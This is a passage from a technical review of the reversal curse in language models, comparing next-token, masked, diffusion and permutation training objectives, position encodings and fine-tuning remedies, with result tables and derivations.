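With the 15% rate, the model gets plenty of practice at finishing a name but very little at starting one. The hardest step is about 180 times rarer than the easiest, compared with about nine times rarer under the uniform rate.

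These odds get worse quickly as texts get longer. For a source and target of ten tokens each, masking at the uniform rate produces the exact reverse query about once in 3.9 million masks. But a model may not need the exact mask, because part of the target may be enough to identify the source. In the eight-token example, 1 in 11 masks at the uniform rate hides the whole source and leaves at least one target token visible, compared with about 1 in 2,000 at 15%.

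The results in the 40% column are hard to explain by frequency alone. A 40% masking rate produces the exact reverse query about twice as often as the uniform rate does. If rarity were the only problem with fixed masking, the 40% rate should do at least as well as MLM-U on short facts.

### The first broad test

In 2024, Kitouni and colleagues compared these losses on five tasks. On all five, the trained models wrote their answers from left to right.

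The simplest task is retrieval from a list of invented records. Each record has a key (the source) and a value (the target), both made of several tokens that no other record uses. The models train on all the records and some of the queries in each direction, then are tested on unseen queries. Next-token training scored 100% on forward queries and 0% on reverse ones. Adding the same text with its tokens reversed left the reverse score at 0%. BERT-style training with 15% of tokens masked scored 21% on forward queries and 22% on reverse ones, and MLM-U scored 100% on both.

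A model could pass this task through a shortcut, treating every relation as symmetric, even though "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* similarly notes that swapping A and B without a valid inverse relation may test whether a model reverses too much. To detect this shortcut, Kitouni and colleagues trained models on chains of three entities, A ⇒ B ⇒ C, and asked about B in each direction. The right answer is C going forward and A going back, so a model that treats the relation as symmetric has no basis for choosing between them. After next-token training on text with the entities swapped but each kept intact, the model named the wrong neighbour 44% of the time, until the researchers put marker tokens around the swapped text. MLM-U scored 100% in both directions.

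The third task uses biographies of 10,000 invented people, and the model must give a person's full name from their birth date. Next-token training again scored 100% forward and 0% in reverse, with or without reversed text. MLM-U scored 100% forward and 68% in reverse.

Kitouni and colleagues also varied the masking rate on these three tasks. The reverse accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Task | Fixed 15% | Fixed 40% | Fixed 85% | MLM-U | Permutation |
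|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key–value retrieval | 22 | 16 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| Non-reciprocal relations | 19 | 35 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Biographies | 0 | 8 | 8 | 68 | 72 |

Permutation modelling and MLM-U score about the same, as the derivation predicts. No fixed masking rate comes close to them, not even 40%, so the rarity of the right mask can't fully explain the failures. On retrieval, the models trained at fixed rates scored between 17% and 27% going forward, about as badly as in reverse, so they have trouble writing out any answer at all rather than a reversal curse specifically. That fits Kitouni and colleagues' other explanation, that a single masking rate gives too little practice at the different stages of an answer.

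### Wikipedia text

WikiReversal is the most realistic of the five tasks. Kitouni and colleagues took Wikipedia passages with annotated facts and kept the facts whose first entity appears before the second in the passage. They used templates to turn each fact into a forward and a reverse question. For example, the questions from a passage about Agostino Magliani included "Where was Agostino Magliani born?" and "Who was born in Laurino?" The training data included every passage and 80% of the questions.

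Three models of about 100 million weights trained from scratch, and the researchers also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open next-token model some 70 times larger. They split the questions in two ways. In one, the forward and reverse questions about a fact are either both in the training set or both in the test set. In the other, the splits are independent, so training may include the forward question and its answer when the test poses the reverse one. The scores are in per cent:

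| Model | Forward, same split | Reverse, same split | Forward, independent | Reverse, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21 | 5.2 | 20 | 9.0 |
| Next-token | 14 | 4.3 | 28 | 6.2 |
| Fixed 15% masking | 3.4 | 2.7 | 29 | 10 |
| MLM-U | 11 | 7.9 | 66 | 46 |

MLM-U has the best reverse score in the same-split test, at 7.9%, but Kitouni and colleagues say this is too low to call a success. It also did worse than next-token training on forward questions. The researchers suspect that MLM-U's harder training task needs larger models. Fine-tuning barely changed Mistral's reverse score, which ended at 5.2%.

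Some of the questions are odd enough to lower every model's score. For example, "Who holds the title of Grand Ayatollah?" has a single answer in the dataset only because the researchers removed facts that would have made it ambiguous.

The independent split is a much easier test of reading but arguably a better test of reversal. When the fact was available as a short question and answer, models trained with MLM-U could often reverse it, while models trained on next-token prediction still couldn't. The counting argument likely explains the gap between 7.9% and 46%. A question and its answer have few tokens besides the source and target, while a passage has dozens, and most masks of a passage leave scattered tokens that look nothing like a question.

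### Planning a path

The last task is a planning problem that Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan introduced in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024). Several paths lead out from one starting node and never meet again. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then gives the start and the goal, and the model has to write out the path between them. In one example the paths are 4, 2, 6, 7 and 4, 3, 5, 1. If the goal is 7, the only choice is at 4, where the model must go to 2 rather than 3.

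Next-token training handles this badly because it supplies the correct earlier nodes at every step. Given the 2, a model can find the 6 by looking up the one connection that leaves 2, without using the goal. Once it has learned this shortcut, the later nodes no longer help it learn the first step. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that finding the right path is then at least as hard as learning parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of ones), which is known to be difficult for neural networks.

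In Kitouni and colleagues' version, a guess at the first step is right half the time. Next-token training scored 50%, training with reversed text scored 49%, and MLM-U scored 100%. A plausible reason is that some masks hide the 2 but show the 6, so the 2 is easy to find by working backwards, and other masks make the problem gradually harder.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again found that next-token training gave chance-level scores on graphs of several sizes. Bachmann and Nagarajan had some success training a model to predict several nodes without seeing the correct earlier ones, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this didn't work consistently. The graph is in the prompt, so even a perfect score is not evidence of latent generalisation.

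### Slow learning and mixed architectures

Models trained with MLM-U learn reverse recall much later than forward recall. On the biographies, forward accuracy levelled off early, while reverse accuracy was still climbing after 20,000 training steps. On WikiReversal, both were still improving slowly after 300,000 steps. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that the right combination of visible and hidden tokens may come up too rarely. That would explain why learning is slow, but not by itself why the reverse direction is slower, because MLM-U hides exactly the target as often as exactly the source when the two are equally long.

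"The Factorization Curse" identifies the difficulty of the MLM-U objective as its main limitation. Predicting the next word is much easier than predicting a distant one from little context, and MLM-U trains on predictions of every difficulty from the start. The paper recommends starting close to next-token prediction and gradually making the task harder.

The models being compared also differed in architecture, not just in training loss. Next-token models used the GPT-2 or Mistral architecture, fixed-rate models used BERT, and MLM-U used a custom network with separate parts for reading the visible tokens and predicting the hidden ones. A footnote reports "consistent results" when all the losses used the custom network, but gives no scores. The paper also has no error bars, which matters for a difference as small as 7.9% against 5.2%, though hardly for a gap between 0% and 100%.

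Kitouni and colleagues also looked for shared structure in the trained networks by projecting the internal representations from the three-entity task onto the two directions in which the representations varied most. Under MLM-U, entities from training and test facts formed similar shapes, shifted relative to each other, while under next-token training they fell into disconnected groups. But the two directions captured only 15.4% and 10% of the variation respectively, so the plots leave out most of what the networks represent.

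### Later evidence on fixed-rate masking

Fixed-rate masking does not always fail. In 2026, Coda-Forno and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large, a pretrained model with 340 million weights, at the standard 15% masking rate. It correctly answered 86.4% of reverse queries about Berglund and colleagues' fictitious celebrities, and 60.2% of those about comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Both training sets stated a large share of the other facts in both directions.

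Pretraining probably accounts for part of the difference from Kitouni and colleagues' results, since BERT-Large had already learned to fill gaps. Name length may account for more of it. Fine-tuning ran for 100,000 steps, and a 15% masking rate hides all of a two-token name about 1 time in 44, compared with 1 in 2,000 for a four-token name. It is less clear that longer masked spans would help, since *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) varied the span length when fine-tuning with masks and found no clear difference.

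Accuracy depends more on whether training ever hides the item that the query asks for. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never masked the source (A in "A > B"), reverse accuracy fell to 0% on both datasets. In the opposite test, they sometimes masked A and the relation but always left B visible. The model then scored 0% on the forward query, even though it had needed B to predict A throughout training. A model with bidirectional attention therefore doesn't learn to give a token as an answer merely by seeing it in training.

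A BERT-style model trained on three-token facts did not reliably learn to recall them in reverse when training masked only the source. It succeeded consistently only when training masked both the source and the target. Fine-tuning only on the missing reverse predictions could therefore fail.

Bidirectional training may also help with ordinary recall. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, continued the pretraining of existing models on new facts from Wikipedia's "Did You Know" entries. Causal models scored 23% lower than bidirectional ones on how reliably they had memorised the facts. This seems to conflict with the WikiReversal results, where next-token training beat both kinds of masking on forward questions in the same-split test. But unlike Zhang and colleagues' models, the WikiReversal models of that size were trained from scratch.

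Newer work makes it easier to separate the effect of the loss from that of the network. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the same GPT-2-style transformer and training settings for next-token prediction and uniform-rate masking, but the masked version still has bidirectional attention. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) removes that difference by training a GPT-style network with causal attention on the any-order loss. Repeating Kitouni and colleagues' retrieval and biography tests with such a network would show how much of MLM-U's advantage comes from the loss alone.

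## Masked diffusion models and the effect of position encoding

A masked diffusion model learns from the any-order loss with a uniform masking rate. It generates text by starting from a row of masks and filling them in step by step. The network is close to an ordinary transformer but uses bidirectional instead of causal attention.

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, the first large model of this kind. It has 8 billion weights and was trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. To answer a prompt, LLaDA starts with a response of only masks. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. To lower the masking rate from $t$ to $s$, it masks a share $s/t$ of its new predictions. If the response starts with eight masks, a step from 1 to 0.75 keeps two tokens, and a step from 0.75 to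 0.5 keeps two more. In theory LLaDA should choose which predictions to keep at random, but it can instead keep those with the highest probability.

The number of steps LLaDA takes to generate text is adjustable. Using fewer steps is faster, but LLaDA fills in several tokens at each step and predicts them independently of one another, which can garble a long name.

Nie and colleagues then taught LLaDA to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on pairs of prompts and responses, hiding tokens only in the responses. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) later scaled diffusion models to 100 billion weights in *LLaDA2.0*, but the main reversal tests used models of 8 billion weights or fewer.

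### Reversal scores

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, fine-tuned a model with 1.1 billion weights on Berglund and colleagues' fictitious celebrities. They hid tokens throughout each text, including the part that would normally serve as the prompt. These are the exact-match scores, in per cent:

| Model | Asked for name, training order | Asked for name, reverse | Asked for description, training order | Asked for description, reverse |
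|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion weights) | 97 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| T5 (3 billion) | 100 | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Masked diffusion (1.1 billion) | 97 | 92 | 49 | 37 |

T5 is an older Google model that reads its input in both directions but writes its answer from left to right. It scored zero on reverse queries, so reading in both directions was not enough by itself to fix the reversal curse.

The diffusion scores include an adjustment called classifier-free guidance. The model predicts each answer token twice, once with the question $c$ in view and once with a row of masks $m$ in its place, and combines the two predictions:

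$$\tilde{p}(x \mid c) \propto \frac{p(x \mid c)^{1+w}}{p(x \mid m)^{w}}$$

With $w = 0.8$, this adjustment favours answers that the question makes more likely over answers that are likely regardless of the question. Without it, reverse accuracy was 85% for names and 28% for descriptions. The adjustment may help because it counteracts the preference for names that were already answers in training. Lampinen and colleagues found this preference in their own fine-tuned model.

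LLaDA's own reversal test needed no fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues collected 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, gave each model one line, and asked for the next line or the previous one. Accuracy was, in per cent:

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |

A survey, *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), says LLaDA broke the reversal curse in experiments. The poem scores are weaker evidence than this suggests. LLaDA's forward and reverse scores are close partly because its forward score is so low. Its lead over Qwen2.5 on previous lines is 4.4 points, or about 22 poems, which is small enough to be chance. The three models also had different training data, so the test can't isolate the effect of the loss.

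A better comparison comes from *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, in which Jeon, Shin and colleagues fine-tuned two diffusion models and three autoregressive ones on facts stated in one order only. Some of the facts were about celebrities and their parents, and others came from T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikipedia. Reverse accuracy, averaged over three runs, was, in per cent:

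| Facts in training | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent first | 48.3 | 50.0 | 15.9 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Child first | 43.7 | 54.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| T-REx | 81.5 | 35.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

On forward queries about the same facts, the diffusion models scored between 62% and 92%.

The columns for Dream and Qwen2.5 are the most informative because they are close to a before-and-after comparison. Dream was initialised from the weights of an autoregressive model (*Dream 7B*, 2025). *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model was Qwen2.5 and that Dream's developers trained it on another 0.6 trillion tokens with the diffusion loss. Reverse accuracy is at most 2.3% for Qwen2.5 and between 35% and 54% for Dream.

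Jeon and colleagues suggest that Dream did worse than LLaDA on T-REx because it kept some left-to-right bias from its earlier training. Dream still predicts each token from the position before it, as autoregressive models do. But it did slightly better than LLaDA on parents and children, so this bias can't be the whole explanation.

Qwen3.5 is a reasoning model, but its scores are poor evidence that reasoning doesn't help with reversal, because the researchers limited every answer to 32 tokens, which leaves almost no room to reason. These facts are also about real people and things, so pretraining may have included some of them in the reverse order, which could be why Llama 3.1 reached 15.9%.

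### What masking leaves unexplained

The usual explanation for these results is that random masking trains a model to predict A from B. Jeon and colleagues point out a gap in it. Hiding A in the training sentence "A is B" gives "[M] is B", where [M] is a mask. From this the model learns to put A to the left of B. The reverse query "B is [M]" asks for A to the right of B. For positions $i < j$, training improves the first of these probabilities and the query depends on the second:

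$$p_\theta(x^i = A \mid x^j = B) \qquad\qquad p_\theta(x^j = A \mid x^i = B)$$

A network with access to token positions could in principle learn the first without learning anything about the second. The loss has no term linking the two, so the link has to come from the architecture.

Jeon and colleagues find it in the storage matrix $Y$, whose entry $Y[A,B]$ is how strongly input token B supports output token A. In a model with one attention layer, the score for A at a masked position $i$ is

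$$(z_i)_A = \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k}\, Y[A, x^k]$$

where $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $k$. If B stands at position $j$, it adds $\alpha_{i,j}\,Y[A,B]$ to the score. Moving B to the other side of the mask can change $\alpha_{i,j}$, but $Y[A,B]$ stays the same. The training sentence and the reverse query therefore draw on the same stored number, and only the attention that routes it can differ.

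Training with A hidden gives the same gradients as next-token training with A and B swapped, so each step raises $Y[A,B]$ and lowers the other entries in the column for B. Next-token training on "A B" doesn't change this column. Masked training sometimes hides A and sometimes B, so it changes the columns for both A and B.

Suppose again that the vocabulary is A, B, C and D and that all of $Y$ starts at zero. The training text is "A B" with A hidden. Half of the mask's attention goes to B, and the other half contributes nothing. One step with a learning rate of 1 adds 0.375 to $Y[A,B]$ and subtracts 0.125 from each of the other three entries in the column. After about 160 steps, $Y[A,B]$ is 10 higher than the others. If attention stays fixed, the probability of A is:

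| Text | Attention to B | After 1 step | After about 160 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[M] B" (training) | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| "B [M]" (reverse query) | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| "B [M]", with little attention to B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Although the model was never trained on the reverse query, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.25 to 0.87 if the model attends enough to B. When it attends little to B, it doesn't use most of the stored evidence.

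The result on storage assumes only that the model has one attention layer, that $Y$ is a single matrix whose entries can vary freely, that B is visible and receives some attention, and that a token's position does not affect its value vector (the information the token passes on). Whether the last assumption holds depends on the position encoding.

### RoPE and ALiBi

Without position information, bidirectional attention treats a text as an unordered collection of tokens. BERT uses an absolute encoding, which adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding of the token at that position. The added vector affects everything the network computes from the token, including its value vector.

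Most current language models use relative encodings, which act only on the attention scores. A score comes from comparing two vectors, a query $q$ from the position that gathers information and a key $k$ from the position that supplies it. RoPE (rotary position embedding) splits both vectors, each $D$ numbers long, into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to its token's position. The score then depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between the tokens and on which comes first:

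$$S = q^\top R(\Delta)\, k$$

The matrix $R(\Delta)$ rotates pair number $s$ by the angle $\theta_s \Delta$, where $\theta_s = 10000^{-2(s-1)/D}$. The first pair turns by one radian per position, and the last by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian. Moving B to the other side of the mask changes $\Delta$ to $-\Delta$. This makes almost no difference for the slowly turning pairs, but it can change the score a lot for the fast ones.

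ALiBi (attention with linear biases) doesn't rotate anything. It adds a number to the score that depends only on relative position and is the same for all tokens:

$$S = q^\top k + b\Delta$$

Jeon and colleagues asked how well attention scores carry over from the training order to the reverse order. A high correlation between the two scores means that keys which score well on one side of the mask also tend to score well on the other. For ALiBi the correlation is exactly 1, because the two scores differ only by a constant. The proof assumes only that $q^\top k$ varies. For RoPE, they prove a lower bound on the expected correlation:

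$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Corr}(S_{\text{fwd}}, S_{\text{rev}} \mid q)\right] \geq \frac{2}{D}\sum_{s=1}^{D/2} \cos(2\theta_s\Delta)$$

For distances of up to 50 positions and vectors of 64, 128 or 256 numbers, the bound is never below 0.337.

The RoPE result needs much stronger assumptions. The mask's query must be normally distributed. Given the query, the pairs of numbers in B's key must vary independently and by the same total amount. Within each pair, the key must vary at least as much along the query's direction as across it. B must be equally far from the mask in both texts, although numerical estimates were also positive for unequal distances of up to 30 positions.

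Jeon and colleagues call these assumptions an idealisation, and their trained models don't fit them. Only about 56% of the pairs met the condition on direction, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for a real network. Their measurements are better evidence. Forward and reverse scores were positively correlated in the trained one-layer models, in LLaDA and in Dream.

Their last main result is about training. Let $u_C$ be the probability that the model gives to a token $C$ in the training text with A hidden, and $v_C$ the probability that it gives to $C$ in the reverse query. If B receives a share $\alpha_B$ of the attention in the first text and $\alpha'_B$ in the second, the gradients of the two losses with respect to column B of $Y$ have the inner product

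$$\alpha_B\,\alpha'_B\left[(1-u_A)(1-v_A) + \sum_{C\neq A} u_C\,v_C\right]$$

Every factor is positive, so a small enough training step that changes only this column also lowers the loss on the reverse query. This assumes only the one-layer setup, with B visible and A the right answer in both texts. But a real training step also changes the queries and keys, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Jeon and colleagues prove that the reverse probability of A tends to 1 in an even simpler model, where B is the only informative token. For RoPE, the proof also keeps the mask's query fixed and requires a condition on its geometry.

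### Changing only the position encoding

The theory predicts that position encoding should affect reversal even when the loss and the data stay the same. Jeon and colleagues tested this with one-layer diffusion models. Each training text contained one lowercase letter and its uppercase partner, with zeros in the remaining positions, and the lowercase letter always came first. With three positions, for example, training included "dD0", "d0D" and "0dD" but never "Dd0". The models had to restore the lowercase letter. Accuracy was, in per cent:

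| Text length | Order | Learned absolute positions | RoPE | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Forward | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| 10 | Reverse | 11.5 | 43.1 | 99.8 |
| 20 | Forward | 97.8 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| 20 | Reverse | 27.8 | 55.7 | 99.5 |

A one-layer autoregressive model scored 0% in reverse at every length from 10 to 40. A diffusion model with learned absolute positions scored only 11.5% at length 10, so the any-order loss was not enough on its own. The three diffusion models fit the training order about equally well but differed greatly in reverse, so position encoding is an inductive bias that affects how they generalise.

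The experiment supports the theory's ranking of the encodings, but the reasons for the gaps are less clear. Jeon and colleagues attribute the low scores with absolute positions to storage, because the position vector $p_j$ also enters the value vector. In a purely linear layer, however, B's contribution to the scores before weighting by attention would be

$$W_U W_V (W_E e_B + p_j) = Y[:,B] + W_U W_V\, p_j$$

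where $e_B$ picks out B's embedding. The last term is the same whatever token stands at position $j$, so the evidence specific to B would still be shared between the two orders. The damage must come from somewhere else. One candidate is the trained network's nonlinear layer, which can mix token and position. Another is attention, because absolute positions change the queries and keys as well.

RoPE's shortfall is hard to blame on weak attention to B. At length 10, B received more attention than any other position in every reverse query tested, with a median share of 0.589, but the models answered fewer than half of these queries correctly. A has to beat every competitor $C$. With B at position $j$ and receiving a share $\alpha_B$ of the attention, the difference between their scores also depends on the rest of the text:

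$$z_A - z_C = \alpha_B\,(Y[A,B] - Y[C,B]) + \sum_{k \neq j} \alpha_k\,(Y[A,x^k] - Y[C,x^k])$$

Correlated attention scores make reversal easier but don't guarantee the right answer, because the zeros and the mask can contribute enough through the second term to make the model predict a wrong letter.

### From one layer to large models

Jeon and colleagues looked for the same signs in LLaDA while fine-tuning it on parent-child pairs in one order. The gradients of the forward and reverse losses pointed in broadly similar directions throughout. The probability of the right answer to reverse queries rose steadily but stayed below that for forward queries. Dream showed the same pattern more weakly.

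This is what the one-layer theory predicts, but it doesn't prove that the same mechanism operates in a network with many layers. The researchers made these measurements only on diffusion models, so it is hard to know whether Llama or Qwen would show the same signs.

The theory also doesn't explain how a model learns which relations are inverses. In the parent-child test, training hides the parent in a statement like "Alice's child is Bob", and the reverse query is "Bob's parent is [M]". Shared storage can explain why Bob is evidence for Alice in both sentences, but not how the model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child". The experiment with letters doesn't test this because it has no relations.

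Another risk is over-reversal, in which a model reverses statements that have no valid inverse. Jeon and colleagues did not test for it, and they warn that ALiBi's high score doesn't make it a better encoding in general. If a model is trained on "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Carol", it should complete "[M] likes Bob" with Alice and "Bob likes [M]" with Carol. But these two prompts are mirror images. If ALiBi's added number depends only on the distance between two tokens, a case that the correlation proof also covers, a bidirectional model with no other information about position would have to give the same answer to both, however many layers it had. Near-perfect reversal in the letter test could therefore partly reflect an inability to tell left from right. Kitouni and colleagues' test on chains of three entities would reveal this, because its two directions have different answers.

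### Reversal failures that remain

Diffusion models still fail on many reverse queries, and on some relations they fail almost completely. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same facts. DiffER is also the name of their proposed remedy. With "A's parent is whom?" as the only question in fine-tuning, the scores were, in per cent:

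| Test question | Gives | Standard LLaDA | With DiffER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | Source | 92.00 | 97.75 |
| Whose child is A? | Source | 24.45 | 28.08 |
| Whose parent is B? | Target | 24.92 | 26.31 |
| Who is B's child? | Target | 46.73 | 49.83 |

LLaDA did no better on "Whose child is A?" than on the reverse queries, even though this is a forward query, which gives A and asks for B. So much of the failure here comes from the change in wording rather than direction.

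LLaDA almost always failed to reverse facts about companies and their chief executives. After training on "A's ceo is whom?", it scored 83.74% on the closest forward question and 77.78% on a reworded one, but only 0.35% and 0.29% on the two reverse queries. These reverse scores are far below its 81.5% on T-REx, and the failure is as severe as the reversal curse in autoregressive models.

He et al. attribute the low scores on companies to imbalanced data. The fine-tuning method is another plausible cause. For the first three passes through the data, masks could hide either entity. For the next fifty, the question stayed visible and masks could hide only the answer, so for most of fine-tuning LLaDA predicted B from A and never A from B. Coda-Forno et al. found that even BERT fails on reverse queries if training never hides the source.

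DiffER combines a change in masking with additional data. If a mask hides any token of a name, it now hides the whole name. He et al. introduced this change because 26.97% of LLaDA's errors were fragments of names, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" instead of "Charles Schermerhorn".

Whole-name masking also makes the full reverse query far more common in training. For a text that consists of a four-token source and a four-token target, and a uniform masking rate, the chance of hiding the whole source and none of the target rises from 1 in 630 to about 1 in 11:

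$$\int_0^1 \left[1-(1-\lambda)^4\right](1-\lambda)^4\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{9} = \frac{4}{45}$$

However, the model is no longer trained to complete a partly visible name, which it must do when it generates the name over several steps.

The additional data state 200 of the facts in both orders. Another 200 texts spell out the inverse relation, as in "A's parent is B. Therefore, A is B's child", with the last word hidden.

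The gains were small. On "Who is B's child?", whole-name masking alone raised accuracy from 46.73% to 48.84%, the reversed statements alone to 47.79%, and the texts about inverse relations alone to 49.17%. If the main obstacle were that the right mask is rare, whole-name masking should have helped much more.

Even the combined gain, to 49.83%, may overstate how well the model generalised. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 1,513, so the test apparently included the 200 facts that appeared in both orders in the training data. DiffER answered 47 more questions correctly than standard LLaDA, and some of those answers may repeat reversed statements from training. On companies, reverse accuracy stayed below 4% for every form of training question, although the training data included 200 of the 1,697 facts in reverse.

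A newer diffusion model, iLLaDA, avoids one possible cause of these failures. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned it with masks over the whole text, including prompts, so the model sometimes has to predict the entity named in a question. It also uses RoPE, and before instruction tuning it did slightly better on average than Qwen2.5 7B on general benchmarks. Nie and colleagues report no reversal scores for it. Repeating the company test on iLLaDA, with and without masks over the questions, would show how much of LLaDA's failure comes from fine-tuning.

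## Changing the fine-tuning objective of an existing model

Turning an autoregressive model into a diffusion model takes a lot of training, 0.6 trillion tokens in Dream's case. A less drastic approach keeps the pretrained model and its left-to-right generation, and changes only how it learns new facts during fine-tuning. The gradient argument implies that any such method must include the target in the model's input when the model predicts the source.

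### Letting a causal model look ahead

Ang Lv, Kaiyi Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, using GLM, a model pretrained to fill in blanks from the text on both sides. GLM also supports next-token prediction, so they could train the same model on the same facts with either loss. They fine-tuned it on Berglund and colleagues' fictitious celebrities, with each name before its description, and then asked for the name given the description. The 2-billion-weight GLM scored 0% after next-token training and 88% after blank-filling. The 10-billion-weight version scored 0% and 74%.

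Their method for Llama, called BICO, adds a similar blank-filling task to a model that has only ever looked backwards. It hides 15% of the tokens, lets every position attend to the text on both sides, and trains the model to predict the hidden tokens. The difficulty is that Llama uses RoPE, and causal attention never exposes it to the rotations for later tokens. BICO therefore treats a later token as if it were an earlier one at the same distance. If $\Delta$ is negative for earlier tokens and positive for later ones, the attention score becomes

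$$S = q^\top R(-|\Delta|)\, k$$

Without this adjustment, the model learned more slowly. By default, half of the training steps use ordinary next-token prediction, because models trained only to fill in blanks wrote on-topic text but had trouble stopping. After training, Llama returns to causal attention and writes from left to right.

BICO raised reverse accuracy on names from 0% to 68% for the 7-billion-weight Llama and to 72% for the 13-billion-weight one, with no loss on forward queries. It failed on facts stated with the description first. Given the name and asked for the description, the two models produced the exact wording only about 1% of the time. BLEU, a more forgiving measure that scores overlapping word sequences from 0 to 100, rose only from 19.7 to 21.0 for the smaller model.

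Lv and colleagues suspect that pretraining leads a model to predict many possible descriptions for one name. The masking rate may also contribute. At 15%, masking hides all of a ten-token description only about once in 170 million tries, so the model rarely has to predict the description from the name alone.

BICO's gains on more practical tasks were small. After BICO training on ordinary school maths problems, Llama solved 6.5% of problems that gave the answer and asked for one of the original quantities, compared with 5.3% after next-token training. When translating phrases in the opposite direction to training, it got 69 out of 100 right, compared with 63 after next-token training and 51 before fine-tuning.

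### Shuffling phrases

Rearranging the training text can also put the target first. In *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) first tried reversing the order of all the tokens in half of the sentences. After training on statements like "A's father is B", Llama-7B still answered only 6–12% of reverse queries, probably because the reversal also applies to the tokens inside each name.

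They then kept phrases whole. A helper model, Vicuna-13B, cuts each sentence into the smallest units that are meaningful by themselves. Whenever a sentence comes up in training, its units stay in order, appear in reverse or appear in random order, each with probability 1/3. Tags mark the altered versions. If the units in their new order are $z_1, \dots, z_M$, and $z_i^t$ is token $t$ of unit $i$, the loss is

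$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(z_i^t \mid z_{<i},\, z_i^{<t})$$

This is the next-token loss on rearranged text. Text about a film can now come before "Daphne" in the model's context, and the model still predicts "Barrington" after "Daphne".

For the statements about fathers and mothers, reverse accuracy rose to about 95%. It ranged from 63% to 97% across four ways of wording the training statements, and was lowest when the statements used the word "child", which doesn't specify which parent is meant, and the question asked for a father or mother. On the fictitious celebrities, the model gave the right name for every description. It also recovered descriptions from names with a BLEU score of 83.9, a task on which BICO had failed. The comparison slightly favours shuffling, because Guo and colleagues took BICO's scores from the original paper, which reports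 training only a small set of added weights.

Cutting the text at meaningful points mattered more for long answers than for short ones. In a shorter training run, five-word units did as well as meaningful units when the answer was a name (97% against 95%), but worse when it was a description (BLEU scores of 44 against 72).

In a test on paired questions and answers, shuffling raised reverse accuracy from 3% to 87% but lowered forward accuracy from 100% to 90%. Shuffling also requires a second model to process every training sentence, and two thirds of the time the main model trains on text that is usually ungrammatical. Guo and colleagues tested only on reversal datasets, so it is unclear how much such text harms the model's ordinary writing.

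### Masked fine-tuning

In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2026) put a partly masked copy of each passage in the prompt and train the model to write out the original. This avoids both the change to attention and the scrambled text.

Take the sentence "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time", and treat each word as one token. Training picks a masking rate at random between 5% and 95% and replaces about that share of the words in a copy of the sentence with masks. The copy goes into the prompt, along with an instruction to restore the original. The answer is the full sentence, and the loss counts only the answer. The next time the sentence comes up, training draws new masks. Three passes might look like this:

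| Masked copy in the prompt | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|
| [M] [M] directed A Journey Through Time | The name from the film |
| Daphne Barrington directed [M] [M] [M] [M] | The film from the name |
| Daphne [M] directed [M] Journey [M] Time | Missing words from scattered clues |

If $\tilde{x}$ is the prompt with the masked copy and $x$ is the original text, whose last token marks its end, the loss is

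$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid \tilde{x},\, x^{<i})$$

Apart from the averaging, the only difference from the ordinary next-token loss is the added $\tilde{x}$, which lets the model use the target when it predicts the source. In the first row of the table, the model predicts "Daphne" from the film's title. It then predicts "Barrington" from both the title and "Daphne", as it would when answering "Who directed A Journey Through Time?" One mask therefore trains every step of producing the name, while a diffusion model needs several different masks to train the same steps.

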